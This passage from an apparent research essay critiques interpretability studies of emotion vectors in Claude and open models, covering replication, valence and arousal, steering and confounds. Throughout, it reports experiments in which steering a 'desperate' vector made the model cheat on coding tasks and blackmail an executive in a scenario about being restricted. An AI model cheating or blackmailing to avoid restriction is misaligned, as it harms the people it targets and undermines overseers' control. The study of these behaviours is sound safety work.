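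Readings at single tokens need particular care. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) rebuilt the vectors in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. For at least 52% of the vectors, the strongest activation fell on a token with no conceptual content. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Models can summarise the sentiment of a passage at a punctuation mark, so these peaks aren't necessarily errors. But they are a reason to average over a passage instead of interpreting the one token with the strongest activation.

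Anthropic could measure the false alarm rate by having people who haven't seen the readings label ordinary transcripts from every level of activation. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using extreme activations to trigger extra review, a use for which false alarms matter less.

### Desperation or a desperate situation

Comparing desperation with 170 other emotions helps distinguish it from sadness, but not from the circumstances that make people desperate. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may track features of a situation, such as how constrained someone is, whether their actions can be undone and how likely they are to be watched.

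Using the same topics for every emotion only partly answers this objection, because stories on the same topic can still describe very different situations. One topic was finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In a "happy" story, a cheerful man buys the ring on his way to work. In a "desperate" one, the man's rent cheque has bounced, his phone is cut off, and he has come to sell his belongings.

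Some of the paper's results fit the situational account well. In the Tylenol example, the user feels great, yet the "terrified" vector becomes more active even on the user's own words. Sofroniew and colleagues think this reflects the model's assessment of the situation, so "danger" might be a better label there. When they added the "desperate" vector in the coding tasks, the model cheated more without visible emotion in its reasoning, as we would expect if the vector meant "there is no legitimate way left to do this".

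But the vectors also carry emotional tone. Adding one after the words "He feels" makes the matching emotion word more likely, and subtracting the "calm" vector in the blackmail scenario produced frantic reasoning in capital letters. The "desperate" vector probably combines an emotion with the situations that usually cause it.

Researchers could pull the two apart with new stories:

| | Character is desperate | Character is calm |
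|---|---|---|
| No good options | A climber stuck on a ledge screams for help | A climber stuck on a ledge waits quietly for rescue |
| Plenty of good options | A student panics over a test he can retake | A student shrugs off a test he can retake |

Subtracting the right column from the left gives a direction for the emotion, and subtracting the bottom row from the top gives a direction for the situation. If only the situation direction made the model cheat, "desperate" would be the wrong label for what the original experiment changed.

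### Whether the 171 words are the right categories

The paper's case for human categories starts with how the vectors are arranged. The component along which they vary most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, across the 45 emotions with ratings. Similar emotions also tend to have similar vectors. But when the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, the largest, "Fear and Overwhelm", had 41 members, including "amazed" and "puzzled". So the 171 emotion words may not each correspond to a distinct state.

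In June 2026, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* repeated the extraction on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. To test whether the results depended on the stories, the team had each model write nine stories for every emotion, then extracted vectors from both models using both sets. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings in any layer.

| | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
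|---|---|---|
| Valence in Apertus | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Valence in Gemma | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Arousal in Apertus | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Arousal in Gemma | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The valence result is similar in every case. Arousal is much clearer with the stories Gemma wrote, whichever model processes them, so at least part of an apparent property of a model depends on which model wrote the stories. Each figure comes from the best of dozens of layers, so it is somewhat inflated. Apertus had no clear valence axis in the first half of its layers, but the correlation exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 with both sets of stories. In Gemma, with the stories Apertus wrote, the correlation peaked before the middle layer and was near zero a few layers later. Someone who tested only a layer two-thirds of the way through, as in the Claude study, could have missed the valence axis.

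Hollowell followed the original procedure more closely, using 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5, and found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the correlation appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included. The clusters were also fairly loose, and about a third of the emotions changed groups when the clustering began from a different random starting point.

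These results support valence more than they support the individual emotion words. Valence may also explain most of the preference experiment, since the more pleasant an emotion is, the better its vector predicts what the model prefers (a correlation of 0.76). But valence doesn't explain the blackmail results. Adding the "happy" vector or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, while adding the "desperate" vector increased it, even though "sad" and "desperate" are both unpleasant. So finer categories than valence help predict what the model will do.

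### What simple word statistics can do

Sofroniew and colleagues say the arrangement of the vectors didn't surprise them, and that a much simpler model would probably show something similar. Hollowell's results in Gemma 2 support this for valence, where the correlation was already 0.48 in the embeddings. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 in the embeddings and rose to 0.67 later in the model.

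Simple word statistics can also identify emotions in stories that never name them. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this on 709 stories that another model had written about 12 emotions, under the same ban on naming the emotion. The method averages the word vectors in each story. Word vectors are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. Averaging them discards word order, so the method can't capture a plot.

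The averages identified the right emotion in 41–51% of new stories, compared with about 8% for guessing. They scored a story with a given emotion above one with a different emotion 84–88% of the time. Directions made from the emotion words alone did so 75–80% of the time. Banning the word "desperate" does not remove the arrests, lost jobs and failed marriages that usually appear near it.

Barenholtz's test shows that recognising unnamed emotions in new stories is weak evidence of anything deeper than vocabulary. The test doesn't measure how much of Claude's performance comes from vocabulary, because Anthropic hasn't released its stories and Barenholtz could not use them. A copy of Claude with random weights would be a useful second null model.

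The Tylenol prompts are much stronger evidence because their wording barely changes. Barenholtz says word averages can't be used to test either these prompts or the steering results, and expects experiments like these to provide the best evidence about the model itself.

### Whether the model uses the vectors

Steering at strength 0.05 looks realistic. It raises the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the added vector by roughly 0.05. On the prompts the researchers used to compare Claude before and after post-training, the average similarity for each of the 171 emotions fell between about −0.04 and 0.05. The preference experiment steered at strength 0.5, well outside that range.

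Some emotion vectors made blackmail more common, and others of the same strength made it less common. This also helps to rule out general disruption, because merely confusing the model would be unlikely to have both effects. But other emotions are a limited control, and in Khan and colleagues' experiments some random directions had more effect than an emotion direction. Comparing the emotion vectors with vectors for urgency, risk or rule-breaking, built from stories in the same way, would be a harder test for Claude.

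Steering mainly shows what a vector can do when researchers change it. To measure how much the "desperate" vector contributes to the unsteered model's blackmail, they could take runs in which that model blackmails someone and replace only the "desperate" part of its activations with the value from runs in which it doesn't. Desperation would be a major cause if the blackmail rate fell from 100% to 20%, but a minor one if it fell only to 90%. The paper's evidence from unsteered runs is correlational. Across six versions of the scenario, the vector was more active in those that led to more blackmail.

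Neither of the replications above includes steering, and *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), a later study of Gemma 2 models, doesn't either. So the replications support the original study's claims about how the vectors are arranged, but not its most striking claims, which are about what the vectors do. Outsiders can't repeat the steering experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public.

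### Whose desperation it is

In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector first rises sharply when the model reads an email in which Kyle, the executive, begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. It is active again when the model, playing Alex, reasons about being restricted. The label fits both passages, although the desperate person in the first is Kyle.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose tone should differ from that of the reply, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI. Readings at the end of the message had little relation to readings at the colon before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply better (0.87) than the readings from the message did (0.59). So before the model starts writing, the vectors reflect something about the reply as well as what the user said.

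The researchers then generated conversations in which the user and the assistant had different emotions. They found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for those of the other speaker. Adding the direction for "the other speaker is afraid" made the model offer reassurance. The same directions worked when the assistant spoke, when the user spoke, and when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to the assistant. The original vectors from the stories resemble the set for the current speaker.

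A strong reading while Claude is replying is therefore better evidence that the reply expresses an emotion, or responds to an emotional situation, than that Claude has that emotion. Claude may be keeping track of how desperate a character is, as a novelist does. Williams lists roleplay among the explanations the evidence leaves open, and the blackmail experiment casts the model as a character called Alex.

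Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the assistant is itself a character the model has learned to play, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the model does. This is a good answer for preventing blackmail, because a blackmail email does the same damage whether the model is desperate or only playing a desperate character, but it doesn't show that the model has an emotion of its own.

The researchers also looked for hidden emotions, using dialogues such as one where someone is angry but sounds calm. An "anger deflection" vector was active while the model drafted its politely worded blackmail email, which could suggest concealed rage, but steering with these deflection vectors had little effect on blackmail. The researchers concluded that the vectors represent not showing an emotion, rather than a hidden emotion that drives behaviour.

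Comparing the model before and after post-training supports the same conclusion. Before post-training, the model already had similar preferences among harmless activities, and steering changed them in much the same way. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before replies, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. It seems to have adjusted how the assistant character sounds, using representations the model had already learned from human writing. This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions.

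It would help to repeat the coding tasks while adding either "I am desperate" or "the other speaker is desperate". If only the first led to cheating, the effect would depend on who is desperate, not just on desperation as a topic.

The other experiment would test for a lasting state. Researchers could tell the model early in a conversation that it is about to be shut down, then later ask it to choose between unrelated gambles. If the news made it more reckless, they could replace the emotional part of its activations as it reads the news with the equivalent part from neutral news, without changing the text. If its choices then returned to normal, something like a mood would have carried over. They should also run a version in which the user receives the bad news instead. If the model became just as reckless, the mood would belong to the conversation rather than to Claude.
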